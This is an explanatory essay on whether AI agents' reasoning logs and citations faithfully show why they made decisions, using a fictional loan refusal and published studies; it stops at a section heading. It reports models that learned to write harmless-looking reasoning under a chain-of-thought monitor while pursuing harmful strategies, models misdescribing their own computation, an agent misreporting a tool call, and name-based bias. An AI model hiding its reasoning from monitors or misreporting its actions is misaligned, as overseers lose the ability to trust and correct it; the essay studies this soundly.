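# Do retrieval-grounded reasoning logs make AI decisions auditable?

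## What a retrieval-grounded reasoning log records, and what it would mean for it to be faithful

A retrieval-grounded reasoning log stores the reasoning an AI agent writes while it makes a decision. It consists of a few sentences of argument, with references to the documents the agent has looked up. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as search or databases and taking actions. Agents can now check loan applications, sort alerts, assess claims and place trades. If a customer contests such a decision months later, or an examiner asks about it, the log is the natural place to look for the reason. But the log may not contain the real reason, because a model that writes well can write a good justification for almost any decision, whether or not that justification led to the decision.

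### A refused loan

Take a fictional lender whose agent decides on loans by itself. The agent fetches an applicant's bank statement and payslip and searches the lender's policy. It adds up debt payments of 1,840 a month, sets them against an income of 4,000 a month, gets 46%, cites the policy's limit of 43% and refuses. The lender's system keeps this log:

| Line | Time | Entry | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
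| 1 | 10:02:11 | Model version 3.1 starts on the application | Software |
| 2 | 10:02:12 | Tool call: fetch applicant's files. Result: DOC-1 (bank statement), DOC-2 (payslip) | Software |
| 3 | 10:02:14 | Tool call: search policy for "debt-to-income limit". Result: DOC-3 (lending policy, section 4.2) | Software |
| 4 | 10:02:19 | "Debt payments are 1,840 a month (DOC-1). Income is 4,000 a month (DOC-2)." | Model |
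| 5 | 10:02:20 | "1,840 / 4,000 = 46%." | Model |
| 6 | 10:02:21 | "The policy limit is 43% (DOC-3). The application is over the limit." | Model |
| 7 | 10:02:22 | Decision: refuse | Model; software carries it out |

Real systems are close to this. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste. A language model first turns the bank's 50-page corporate lending policy into 36 rules. It then checks each application against each rule and writes a verdict with a justification drawn from the application. Eleven real applications produced 396 verdicts, and the prototype flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about, along with some its staff had missed. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *MortarBench* that US mortgage firms have also begun to use agents that answer loan officers' questions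 about bank statements. The best model in their tests scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. Both kinds of system assist a human reviewer, whereas the fictional agent refuses the loan without one.

### How the agent produces the log

The agent runs in a loop, with each observation feeding into the next state. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes a run as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's state at a given step, a is the action it takes (often a tool call) and o is the observation that comes back. Lines 2 and 3 of the log are two turns of this loop. In each, the model outputs a request, software fetches the text, and the text is added to the model's input.

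Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and placing them in a model's input so that it can answer from them. The search is separate from the model that answers. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), searched for the 30 passages that best matched a question, re-ranked them with a second program and gave the top five to the model.

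By line 4, the loan model's input is one long text made up of the lender's instructions, the application, the bank statement, the payslip and section 4.2 of the policy. The model also has its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, which hold whatever it learned about lending from its training texts. Any word of the log can come from either the input or the weights.

The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This process produces the sum in line 5, the citation in line 6 and the word "refuse" in line 7. The model writes its reasons the same way, and no separate component examines the computation and reports on it.

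Most current models also write a chain of thought before the answer, in which the model appears to work the answer out. Each token becomes part of the model's input, so this text can influence what the model writes next. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model restates the problem, tries approaches, drops those that fail and draws on all this for its final answer. A firm that uses Claude never receives the raw text. It receives either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. It also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to pass back to Anthropic's servers on the next turn. OpenAI also withholds the raw text on its hosted models, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, but its open-weight gpt-oss models, which a lender could run on its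 own machines, return it.

If the fictional lender rents its model from one of these companies, lines 4 to 6 of the log are either another model's summary of the chain of thought or a separate text that the model wrote for the record after it had finished thinking.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes one way to produce citation markers. Software splits each document into sentences, the model writes its statement with a citation in a fixed format, and software converts that citation into a quotation and a location, such as a page range or a span of characters. Because software extracts the quotation from the document itself, Anthropic can guarantee that every citation points to a real passage in the documents supplied. This rules out invented sources, which were once a common failing, but it doesn't show that the model used the passage it cited.

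### Which lines rest on the model's word

The last column of the table matters because ordinary programs can record lines 1 to 3 without the model's help. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard fields for such records, has fields for the model that responded, the identifier and relevance score of each retrieved document, the arguments and result of each tool call, and the settings that control how software picks tokens. These entries can still be wrong for ordinary reasons. For example, the standard warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one. But the model cannot change the entries by describing events differently. In line 3, the model chose the search words, but the software recorded them.

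Lines 4 to 6 have no such backing. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a log in which the agent records its intentions, observations and inferences at every step. They add independent programs that intercept the tool calls, because an agent can misreport even those. One of their agents reported a search in the Montreal region when its call was for Ashburn. Comparing the two records exposes such errors, but it cannot verify the agent's stated reasons, which Vispute and Kadam concede remain the agent's own framing.

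In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks the same component, called the listener, in two separate runs. In one run, it checks the listener because it plans to go through the system layer by layer, and in the other, because it noticed "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls are identical, so even with a complete record of them, an auditor couldn't tell the two runs apart.

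Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, make the same distinction in the record of a fictional share purchase. The inputs, retrieved context, model version, authorization and broker's confirmation all come from records that the agent cannot change. Only the rationale and its stated confidence depend on the agent's own account. Some guidance does not separate the two kinds of record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls and outputs, along with reasoning traces that include "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Software can record that section 4.2 was in the model's input, but a log of inputs and outputs does not show how that section influenced the decision, and the model's own statement about its influence is what is in doubt.

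### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for this doubt. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful log therefore names the factors that produced the decision and omits none that mattered. The loan log would be unfaithful if the debt ratio played no part in the refusal, or if something the log omits, such as the applicant's name, also contributed. In either case the log would not match the process it describes, but the mismatch would not imply that the model lied.

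The loan log is about as plausible as a log can be, but that is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Likewise, a lender's staff might catch more bad refusals by reading logs even if the logs were unfaithful.

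The standard needs two qualifications to be usable. First, an explanation is always shorter than the computation it describes, so it always loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A log might be faithful enough for applications far over the limit but not for borderline ones. Second, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model. One common proxy is the counterfactual test, in which researchers change one part of the input, run the system again, and check whether the decision and the stated reasons change as they should.

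### A supporting document and a document the model used

Citations raise the same problem in a sharper form. A reviewer who sees the reference to DOC-3 in line 6 can ask whether section 4.2 supports the statement, which is called citation support or, in some papers, citation correctness. The reviewer can also ask whether the model relied on section 4.2 when it produced the statement, which is called citation faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness formally. Let A be the set of retrieved documents, s a statement and a the document it cites. The citation (s, a) is faithful if a belongs to A, a supports s, and a had a causal influence on s. By this definition, a faithful citation must have support, but a citation with support is still unfaithful if the document had no causal influence on the statement.

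The gap is easy to see in the loan case because 43% is a well-known number. It was the highest ratio of monthly debt to monthly income allowed for a General Qualified Mortgage, a category of US home loan that gives lenders some protection from liability. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) replaced that limit with thresholds based on price. A model trained on public text has very probably met the figure many times, so it may have read the 43% in line 6 from section 4.2, or it may have recalled it from training and then cited the document in its input that agreed. The second possibility is called post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer first and then attaching reasons or citations that fit it. Wallat and colleagues, whose experiments point to post-rationalization in a model built for RAG, use the capital of Germany as an example. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites a page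 that names Berlin as the capital may have used the page or may have already known the answer, and the output is the same either way.

The refusal is also the same either way, but the difference matters once the policy changes. Suppose the lender raises its limit to 50% and the applicant tries again at 46%. A model that works from section 4.2 will now approve the loan, while one that works from memory will write 43% and refuse again. A reviewer who opens the policy will then see that section 4.2 no longer supports the figure in the log. Before the change, the same reviewer could have checked every citation in every log and found them all correct without learning whether the model was working from the policy or from memory.

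Wallat and colleagues derive two testable requirements from their definition. If a tester alters the relevant passage in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get it from somewhere else. If the tester adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Meeting both requirements would not prove that a citation is faithful, but failing either counts against it.

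### What an auditor may want to know

People who call a decision auditable may have different things in mind, and a log can serve one purpose well and another badly.

An auditor may want to know which documents the agent had, which tools it called, which model version ran and what it decided. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention. For this, the reviewer relies mostly on the log lines that software wrote.

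An auditor may want to know whether the decision was justified. The reviewer can check this by opening the three documents and redoing the sum, using the model's reasons only as a guide to what to check. Toles and colleagues reviewed the errors of the best model they tested and found that it had treated a one-time housing payment as recurring because the payment might recur. If 150 of the applicant's 1,840 was a similar one-time payment, the true ratio is 1,690 / 4,000, or 42.25%, and the lender should not have refused on this ground. The log could still be a faithful account of how the agent went wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing an explanation of what a model did with a sound argument for the right answer.

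The auditor may instead want to know why the agent decided as it did, and this is the only question for which faithfulness matters in its own right. The reason matters to the applicant even when the refusal is justified. If the ratio produced the refusal, then cutting debt payments by 120 a month, to 1,720, brings the application down to the limit. If something else produced it, paying off debt may change nothing. The agent may also have discriminated against an applicant whom it had valid grounds to refuse. Toles and colleagues inserted deposits into bank statements, varied only the sender's name, and asked seven models which deposits might come from abroad. The models picked out 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. If a lender's agent reacted to names in this way, all its refusals could be within policy and the lender could still have a serious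 problem with the applications that the policy leaves to judgment.

Views about reasoning logs differ mainly over this last purpose. Some people think the log shows why the agent decided as it did. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) presents its audit trail as a record of why an agent acted, and *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) claims that its agent's saved logs let people review past decisions and the reasons behind them. Others think the log is a convincing account that need not match what produced the decision. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) repeats a warning that disclosing a chain of thought may create an illusion of explainability. Still others treat the log as testimony, which Ren and colleagues call "a claim to test, not a record".

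The disagreement comes down largely to four questions of fact:

- Did the model use the documents it cites? In the loan case, did the 43% come from section 4.2 or from training?
- Does the written reasoning come before the decision and cause it, or had the model in effect settled on refusal before it wrote line 4?
- What does the log leave out? A factor such as the applicant's name could have changed the outcome without appearing in any line.
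- Can someone else rebuild the decision from the record and repeat it, by running the same model version on the same three documents and getting a refusal again?

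## The case that these logs make decisions auditable

Most software records show what happened but not why. Supporters of reasoning logs think AI agents close this gap because they write down their reasons as they work. Seifried (2025), in *The Reasoning Revolution*, gives an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body where he is chief innovation officer. Someone asked him why he had created a database entry two months earlier, and he couldn't remember. The database's own log showed only that the entry came through an access token he had set up for AI tools. He searched his stored AI conversations and found his request and the model's reasoning. He had asked Claude to create a project in one database, and Claude had picked another because its tables seemed "more appropriate". The investigation took 15 minutes, and he says one like it used to take hours.

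Seifried did not test whether that reason caused Claude's choice. But he found a specific, believable answer in the stored text and none in the database log, and a lender's complaints staff would want to find that kind of answer in the loan log.

### The log is older than the complaint

The refused applicant may complain months later, perhaps alleging discrimination. If the lender wrote its reasons then, it could choose them to answer the complaint. The agent wrote lines 4 to 6 at 10:02 on the day of the refusal, before there was any complaint. As long as nobody can alter the stored log, later events cannot have influenced what it contains.

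FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, relies on this argument. It tells firms to record decisions as they occur instead of reconstructing them later, and it sorts systems into four tiers. At tier 0, a firm keeps almost no records. At tier 1, it can reconstruct what happened but not why. Tier 2 covers customer-facing decisions and regulated activities that require an explanation, and from this tier up the agent should write out its reasoning before each tool call. Tier 3 is for fully autonomous systems like the fictional lender's, and it adds the complete context of each decision. FINOS concedes that a firm cannot fully reach tier 3 with a model whose provider hides its internal reasoning, which would exclude a lender that uses Claude or one of OpenAI's hosted reasoning models.

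The timing of an official's reasons also matters in American administrative law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a Memphis park without explaining why no other route would do. The defendants later submitted affidavits, written for the lawsuit, that supported the decision. The Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalizations and ordered a review of the record that the Secretary had in front of him when he decided. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) states the general rule that a court may uphold a US agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Courts don't apply this rule to acts of Congress, which they regularly uphold on grounds that Congress never gave.

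The legal rule supports writing reasons early, but it doesn't treat early reasons as proof of what motivated the official. The U.S. Supreme Court held that when officials recorded findings at the time, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith before a court will question them about their thinking. The court then judges the decision on the recorded grounds. An agent, which works much faster than a government department, can settle on a refusal and write a justification within the same second. A timestamp of 10:02:21 therefore shows that the justification wasn't a reply to the complaint, but it could still be a rationalization.

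### Anyone can open the documents

The applicant's lawyer or a bank examiner can open section 4.2 and check the limit given in line 6 without trusting the model. If the log recorded only that the applicant's finances were weak, the lawyer or examiner would have nothing to look up. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) proposes that every system action come with a claim, the evidence for it, a level of uncertainty and the relevant rule, so that people can contest the decision point by point.

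*ScenarioBench* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) turns this idea into a scoring rule for systems that check compliance with a policy. A system may cite only clauses that it retrieved itself from the same policy database that the evaluators use. The loan agent could not cite a section it had never fetched, even if that section was the right one to cite. Atf and Lewis argue that this rule makes explanations falsifiable.

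A test of the rule used 16 invented cases about Canadian marketing messages. A rule engine decided all 16 correctly, but at first its explanations covered only 54% of the clauses that a complete justification needed. One further pass raised this to 100%, and the decisions were still all correct. A reviewer checking the justification is clearly better off with the fuller version. But the scores don't indicate that the added clauses affected the decisions, so a complete set of citations can't by itself show what a decision depended on.

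### The answer follows the reasoning

Unlike a letter drafted after a committee has voted, a language model's reasoning can affect the decision, because the model has that text in its input when it writes the decision. Let *x* be everything in the loan model's input at the start, *r* the reasoning it writes and *y* the decision. The model produces the reasoning with probability p(r | x) and then the decision with probability p(y | x, r). If line 5 had come out at 42%, the text before the decision would have supported approval, and the model might well have approved.

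This is the most important argument for the view because it shows how the written reasons could be the actual ones, though it doesn't show that they are. The second probability depends on *x* as well as *r*, so the model could decide directly from the bank statement, or from the applicant's name, and make little use of its own reasoning. Researchers have to measure how much the decision changes when the reasoning changes.

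The argument also applies only to text the model wrote before deciding. If the lender rents a model whose provider hides the chain of thought, *r* is that hidden text. Lines 4 to 6 could still match it, but they did not lead to the refusal.

### Officials give written reasons too

Auditing an official's decision doesn't involve examining their brain. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a report on a job application, which may call a candidate's references unconvincing but never describes what happened in the committee members' neurons. On this view, it would be unfair to reject the loan log because it doesn't describe the model's internal computation. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, likewise think that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate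 how transparent human decisions are.

Philosophers dispute how far this goes. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reconstructs and rejects Zerilli and colleagues' argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from it. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

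Defenders of logs can avoid much of this dispute, because they need only an equal standard. The trouble is that the human standard is already quite demanding. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reviewed what US law asks of people who must explain a decision and recommended a similar standard for AI for the time being. In their account, an explanation should let an observer tell how far a particular input determined the outcome. It should answer at least one of these questions:

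- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

In their example, a bank may treat income as decisive for a loan, but it should not rely on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases. By this standard, an auditor must be able to tell from the loan log whether the debt ratio really decided the outcome, that is, whether the log is faithful.

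Auditors of human decisions also have evidence beyond written reasons, and they need it because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, people often explain their own decisions inaccurately. Courts can hear testimony. In US cases about jobs or housing, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude one race can be enough to make the decision maker explain them. The comparison with officials therefore supports accepting an agent's written reasons only alongside other kinds of evidence.

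### Building the record into the system

Engineers who share this view try to make it hard for a model to fill a log with empty prose. They often give the model a fixed form, with an identifier for every document, and use a separate program to reject any form that breaks the rules.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) goes further and makes the record a condition of acting. Its data format, Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence, has separate fields for the claim, the type of claim (factual, causal, predictive and so on), the premises, the evidence, any tests the claim failed, any missing information and the verdict. Software rejects any record that breaks the format, and it adds corrections as new versions without changing old ones. The central rule is "no durable state change without a record", so the lender's system would not carry out the refusal in line 7 until it had a record with a verdict.

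Chang and Chang illustrate this with a simulated flood rescue. A forecasting model gives a boat trip through the North Channel a success score of 0.92. The record also shows that the forecast is unreliable, because its support score is only 0.28 and it lies well outside the conditions the model covers. The verdict is to defer, and a drone inspection is listed in the record as the way to settle the question. After the drone finds debris, the channel is rejected in a new version of the record, and a detour is approved in a further record. In the loan case, a similar rule could delay the refusal until someone established whether a 150 housing payment on the bank statement recurs.

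The two authors distrust what models write. They argue that language models lack the machinery of reasoning altogether, and they cite experiments in which a chain of thought misreported what drove the answer. They want a record that other programs and people can check. They stress that its scores measure compliance with TRACE's own declared policy, not the quality of the reasoning. The automatic checks verify "field consistency, not field truth", so a model that invents evidence could pass all of them. The authors report no performance results, but they list findings that would count against the design. For example, they would regard the record as "an archive, not an instrument" if an agent that must pass through these checks did no better than an identical agent without them.

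TRACE does guarantee that the record affects what happens, because the lender's system does nothing without it. But a model that had already produced a refusal could then fill in the fields with whatever would get that refusal accepted.

In *Auditable by Construction*, Lunyakin (2026) has a program choose the documents, and every step of that program can be recorded. Ordinary keyword search ranks passages by how well their words match the question, and an auditor can learn little from a matching score. Lunyakin's system searches a graph, a network that links companies, filings, pages, financial concepts and reporting periods. The program finds the items the question mentions, follows links outward from them, lowers each passage's score according to the type and number of links followed to reach it, and drops weak candidates. It cannot cross into another company's documents. It records the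 links it followed and those it rejected, with the reasons.

One test question asked for Amazon's net income in 2019. Keyword search put a page from Nike's annual report first, with a score of 31.59, just ahead of the correct Amazon page at 31.58. The graph search started from "Amazon", "net income" and "fiscal 2019" and ranked the correct page first. Its record also showed that the next two passages came from the wrong year, 2017, because the program treats the year as a preference rather than a strict limit. The language model gave the right answer, $11,588 million, with either search.

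On 145 questions about company reports, the evidence cited in answers based on graph search matched the answer key with an F1 score of 0.515, compared with 0.463 for keyword search. None of the 426 passages selected with graph search came from the wrong company, compared with 73 of the 435 selected with keyword search. But the answers were no more accurate with graph search. A strict automatic scorer marked 11.0% of them correct, compared with 11.7% for keyword search.

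Lunyakin reports the lack of improvement and does not claim that graphs improve accuracy in general. The pool held only 189 passages, which made the search fairly easy. Lunyakin also warns that reviewers still need to inspect the citations, and that nobody has yet measured whether the search record helps them work faster or catch more errors.

The program that did the searching recorded its own steps, so the search record is faithful in a way that lines 4 to 6 of the loan log may not be. But it covers only the search. Once the language model receives the passages, it could still post-rationalize, and the citation score can't detect that.

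### The anti-money-laundering study

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested both the citations and what happens when the cited evidence is removed. Banks run software that flags possible money laundering, and staff decide whether to dismiss each alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case. In the study, a language model makes this decision and must justify it from documents.

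The data are synthetic because banks rarely release real ones. The main dataset contains over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. The simulator AMLSim supplied further transactions with known laundering patterns. Torres and colleagues counted suspicious alerts as "escalate", clearly normal ones as "dismiss" and borderline ones as "monitor". Where the data had dates, they used the earliest 70% of alerts for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing.

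In the full system, software first compiles an evidence file for each alert, containing policy texts, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, each with an identifier. The model then fills in a form with its decision, its confidence, its reasons, and separate lists of supporting evidence and of contradicting or missing evidence. It must cite at least one item in every paragraph. A checking program looks for citations to items that are not in the file and for amounts or dates that disagree with the evidence. If it finds any, it sends the errors back to the model for a new version.

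Torres and colleagues accept that a model can pass all these checks with what they call "decorative citations", so they add counterfactual tests. The language model proposes small changes to the alert that should reverse the decision, such as removing a suspicious transaction link. A separate rules program or scoring model checks whether each change matters, and the language model then runs again on the altered alert. The system also removes important evidence to see whether the decision and the reasons change.

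They compared the full system with five others: simple rules, a conventional machine-learning model, a model that analyses networks of transactions, a language model without retrieval, and a language model with retrieval but no counterfactual tests. On F1 for escalation, the rules scored 0.29, the conventional model 0.51 and the network model 0.56. The three language-model systems scored as follows:

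| Measure | What it bears on | No retrieval | Retrieval only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation F1 | Quality of decisions | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Citation validity | Whether the cited item exists | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | Support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual faithfulness | Use, in part | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Numerical inconsistency (lower is better) | Accuracy of the reasons | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
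| Policy hallucination (lower is better) | Accuracy of the reasons | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the evidence file. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose names and numbers appear in the evidence they cite. Line 6 of the loan log would pass both tests whether the model read the 43% in section 4.2 or recalled it.

Of these figures, only counterfactual faithfulness bears on whether the model used its evidence. To compute it, Torres and colleagues removed an important cited item and reran the model. They checked whether the model stopped citing the item and whether it adjusted its "rationale/decision" in the expected direction. In the loan case, the tester would remove section 4.2. A model that relied on that section should report that it can't find the limit, while one that works from memory may refuse again for the same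 reason.

Retrieval alone scored 0.57, so the model failed to respond properly in about four cases out of ten, even though 96% of its citations were valid. The full system still failed in about a quarter of cases. These results support the defenders' hope that better design can make citations more faithful, but they also show that valid citations don't reliably indicate a faithful log.

The 0.76 warrants caution. The checking program rejects citations to missing items, so the model may stop citing a removed document simply because the software won't let it continue. The slash in "rationale/decision" leaves it unclear whether a model that kept its decision but wrote new reasons would pass. If it would, the score could reward the behaviour the test is supposed to catch. The full system also uses evidence removal as one of its checks, so part of its lead over retrieval alone may come from already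 using the same kind of check as the test. The paper refers to a fuller description of the protocol but doesn't include it. It also doesn't name the two language models it used or give margins of error.

Torres and colleagues call evidence support an imperfect proxy for auditability and want experts to review the explanations. They warn that gains on synthetic data may not carry over to real banks, and they treat counterfactual tests as an aid to judgment, not as ground truth. Because repeated runs take time and money, they suggest sending only the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts through the full process. A bank that followed this advice would test the explanations for only some of its decisions.

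### What the view has to show

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) holds that a claim about an agent is auditable only if the auditor can obtain the relevant records and someone has specified, before the check, the policy, the scope, which records will be used, who writes each one, and how to reach a verdict. Some checks will end with the verdict "undecidable". The claim that the loan agent fetched section 4.2 before refusing does well by this standard, because software wrote lines 2 and 3 and recorded when the decision came. The claim that the agent refused because the ratio was over the limit does badly, because only the model's own lines address it and nothing in the log could show them to be wrong.

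The defenders therefore need evidence from outside the log about how the model behaves. They have to show that the decision changes when the written reasoning changes, so that p(y | x, r) depends on *r*. They also have to show that the applicant's name, or anything else the log leaves out, does not affect the decision directly or by shaping the reasoning. A name could shape the reasoning by making the model more likely to count the 150 housing payment as a regular debt. Finally, they have to show that the figures in the reasoning come from the documents it cites for them. If tests established all this for a particular model and kind of loan, an auditor could reasonably read its logs as the reasons for its decisions. A removal test like that of Torres and colleagues could supply part of the evidence, provided the testers ran it on real applications and scored changes in the decision separately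 from changes in the explanation.

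## The case that they are plausible accounts, and the view that they are testimony to be checked

Defenders of reasoning logs still need evidence about how the model behaves. Sceptics think much of that evidence already exists and counts against the logs. To them, lines 4 to 6 of the loan log are one more output of the model and deserve no special trust as a description of how it reached the refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues for this view. It supports keeping the written reasoning, which helps people communicate with models and find errors, but objects to treating it as an explanation without further checks.

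The practice Barez and colleagues object to is common. They collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them. About 24% presented chain of thought as making their own system interpretable. The share was higher in some risky fields, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous vehicles. GPT-4o gave reasons with each answer, but instead of relying on them, the researchers classified 100 of the papers themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 83%.

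Barez and colleagues call written reasoning faithful only if it is sound, it discloses everything relevant that caused the answer, and the answer depends on it. To test dependence, they would reverse a statement and see whether the conclusion changes. If line 5 of the loan log were changed to 42% and the model still refused, that figure would be irrelevant to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition doesn't require soundness, so under it a log can faithfully record a mistake. Disclosure and dependence matter more to an auditor who wants to know why the agent refused, and most of the sceptics' evidence concerns them.

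### What training rewards

Standard training does not directly teach a model to describe itself accurately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write out the two usual objectives. When a model learns from examples, training adjusts its weights θ to maximise

Σ log p_θ(y | x),

which is the total log-probability of the desired output y for each input x. When it learns by reinforcement, training maximises

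Σ E[Reward(x, ŷ)],

which is the expected score of the outputs ŷ that the model itself produces. Every term in both sums involves one input and the output for it.

A stated reason, however, has implications for other inputs. If the loan model refused only because 46% is over the limit, it should approve the same application at 42%. Training might penalise a refusal at 42% as a wrong answer, but neither sum has a term that penalises the explanation at 46% for being false. Pres and colleagues propose adding a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) that scores two outputs together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. They list faithful chain of thought among its possible uses. They accept that ordinary training might produce consistency without this function, given enough data and a capable enough model. But they argue that developers are running out of public text and that models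 still change their answers to suit the user.

Training on human preferences also encourages models to write text that people like. A person rating line 6 can judge whether it is clear and agrees with the policy, but can't see whether the model used the policy. Rewarding good-looking logs may not help either. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies.

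### More than one route to an answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the internal features that contributed to its answer. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers found two parallel calculations that together produced 95. One estimated the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5.

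The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. But the trace showed the same parallel calculations as before.

They also tested whether the last-digit feature affected the output. The same feature was active when the model completed the year 1995 in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

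The schoolbook method is a correct way to add, so checking the explanation's arithmetic could not have revealed the mismatch. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition by another, from explanations in its training text. A model that decides loan applications may likewise learn which ones to refuse from one set of patterns and learn how to word a refusal from the policies and letters it was trained on.

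Barez and colleagues think this gap is likely to persist because current language models are built on transformers, in which many components process the input at once. A written explanation goes one step at a time and can follow at most one of the routes from input to answer. The routes can also replace one another. A model may get the square root of 144 by recalling it, calculating it and matching it to similar problems, so if a tester deletes the written step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12. Likewise, the loan model might still refuse the loan if line 5 were deleted, because it can compare 1,840 with 4,000 without writing down the ratio.

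Backup routes also make this kind of test harder to interpret. If deleting line 5 changes nothing, the line may have contributed nothing, or it may have contributed until its deletion, when another route replaced it. A deletion test gives the same result in both cases, so it may understate the importance of the written reasoning.

Two other findings weaken the defenders' argument that the reasoning must matter because it is part of the model's input when the model decides. Arcuschin and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found models making an error in one step and silently correcting it later. In one illustration, a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 but then uses the correct length, 13, to get the perimeter. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer. Pfau and colleagues found that meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, can help suitably trained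 models solve problems they had failed before. Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of what the tokens mean.

### How much of this applies to the loan log

The addition example is weaker evidence against the loan log than it first appears, because Claude answered in one word and explained afterwards, whereas the loan model may write lines 4 to 6 before it decides. The Anthropic researchers also found that the same model's written steps matched its computation when it worked out the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about parallel routes comes from smaller models. They also discuss the view that models need written steps for hard problems, and present judging faithfulness task by task as one reasonable response.

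An agent's reasoning may also have more influence than a chatbot's. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Before You Commit* that agents reuse their written reasoning in later steps and store it in memory, so one unsupported statement can affect much of what follows. They call reasoning faithful when the available evidence supports it, which is different from describing the real cause. Still, if the loan agent wrongly wrote in line 4 that a 150 payment recurs each month, that sentence could well lead to the refusal.

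Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticise a test that sceptics often use, in which a chain of thought counts as unfaithful if it omits a planted hint that changed the answer. They think this confuses unfaithfulness with the incompleteness of any short explanation. On multi-step questions, many of the chains that failed this test, and more than half in some models, counted as faithful on other tests.

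This defence helps a researcher who wants to know whether the written steps contributed to the decision, but it doesn't help the refused applicant much. Suppose lines 4 to 6 all contributed to the refusal, but so did the applicant's name. Even if we call that log incomplete instead of unfaithful, it still omits what the applicant has grounds to complain about. The loan decision also takes only one division and one comparison, so the model may not need its written steps. The sceptics' doubts therefore apply more strongly here than they would to a long proof.

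### People misreport their reasons too

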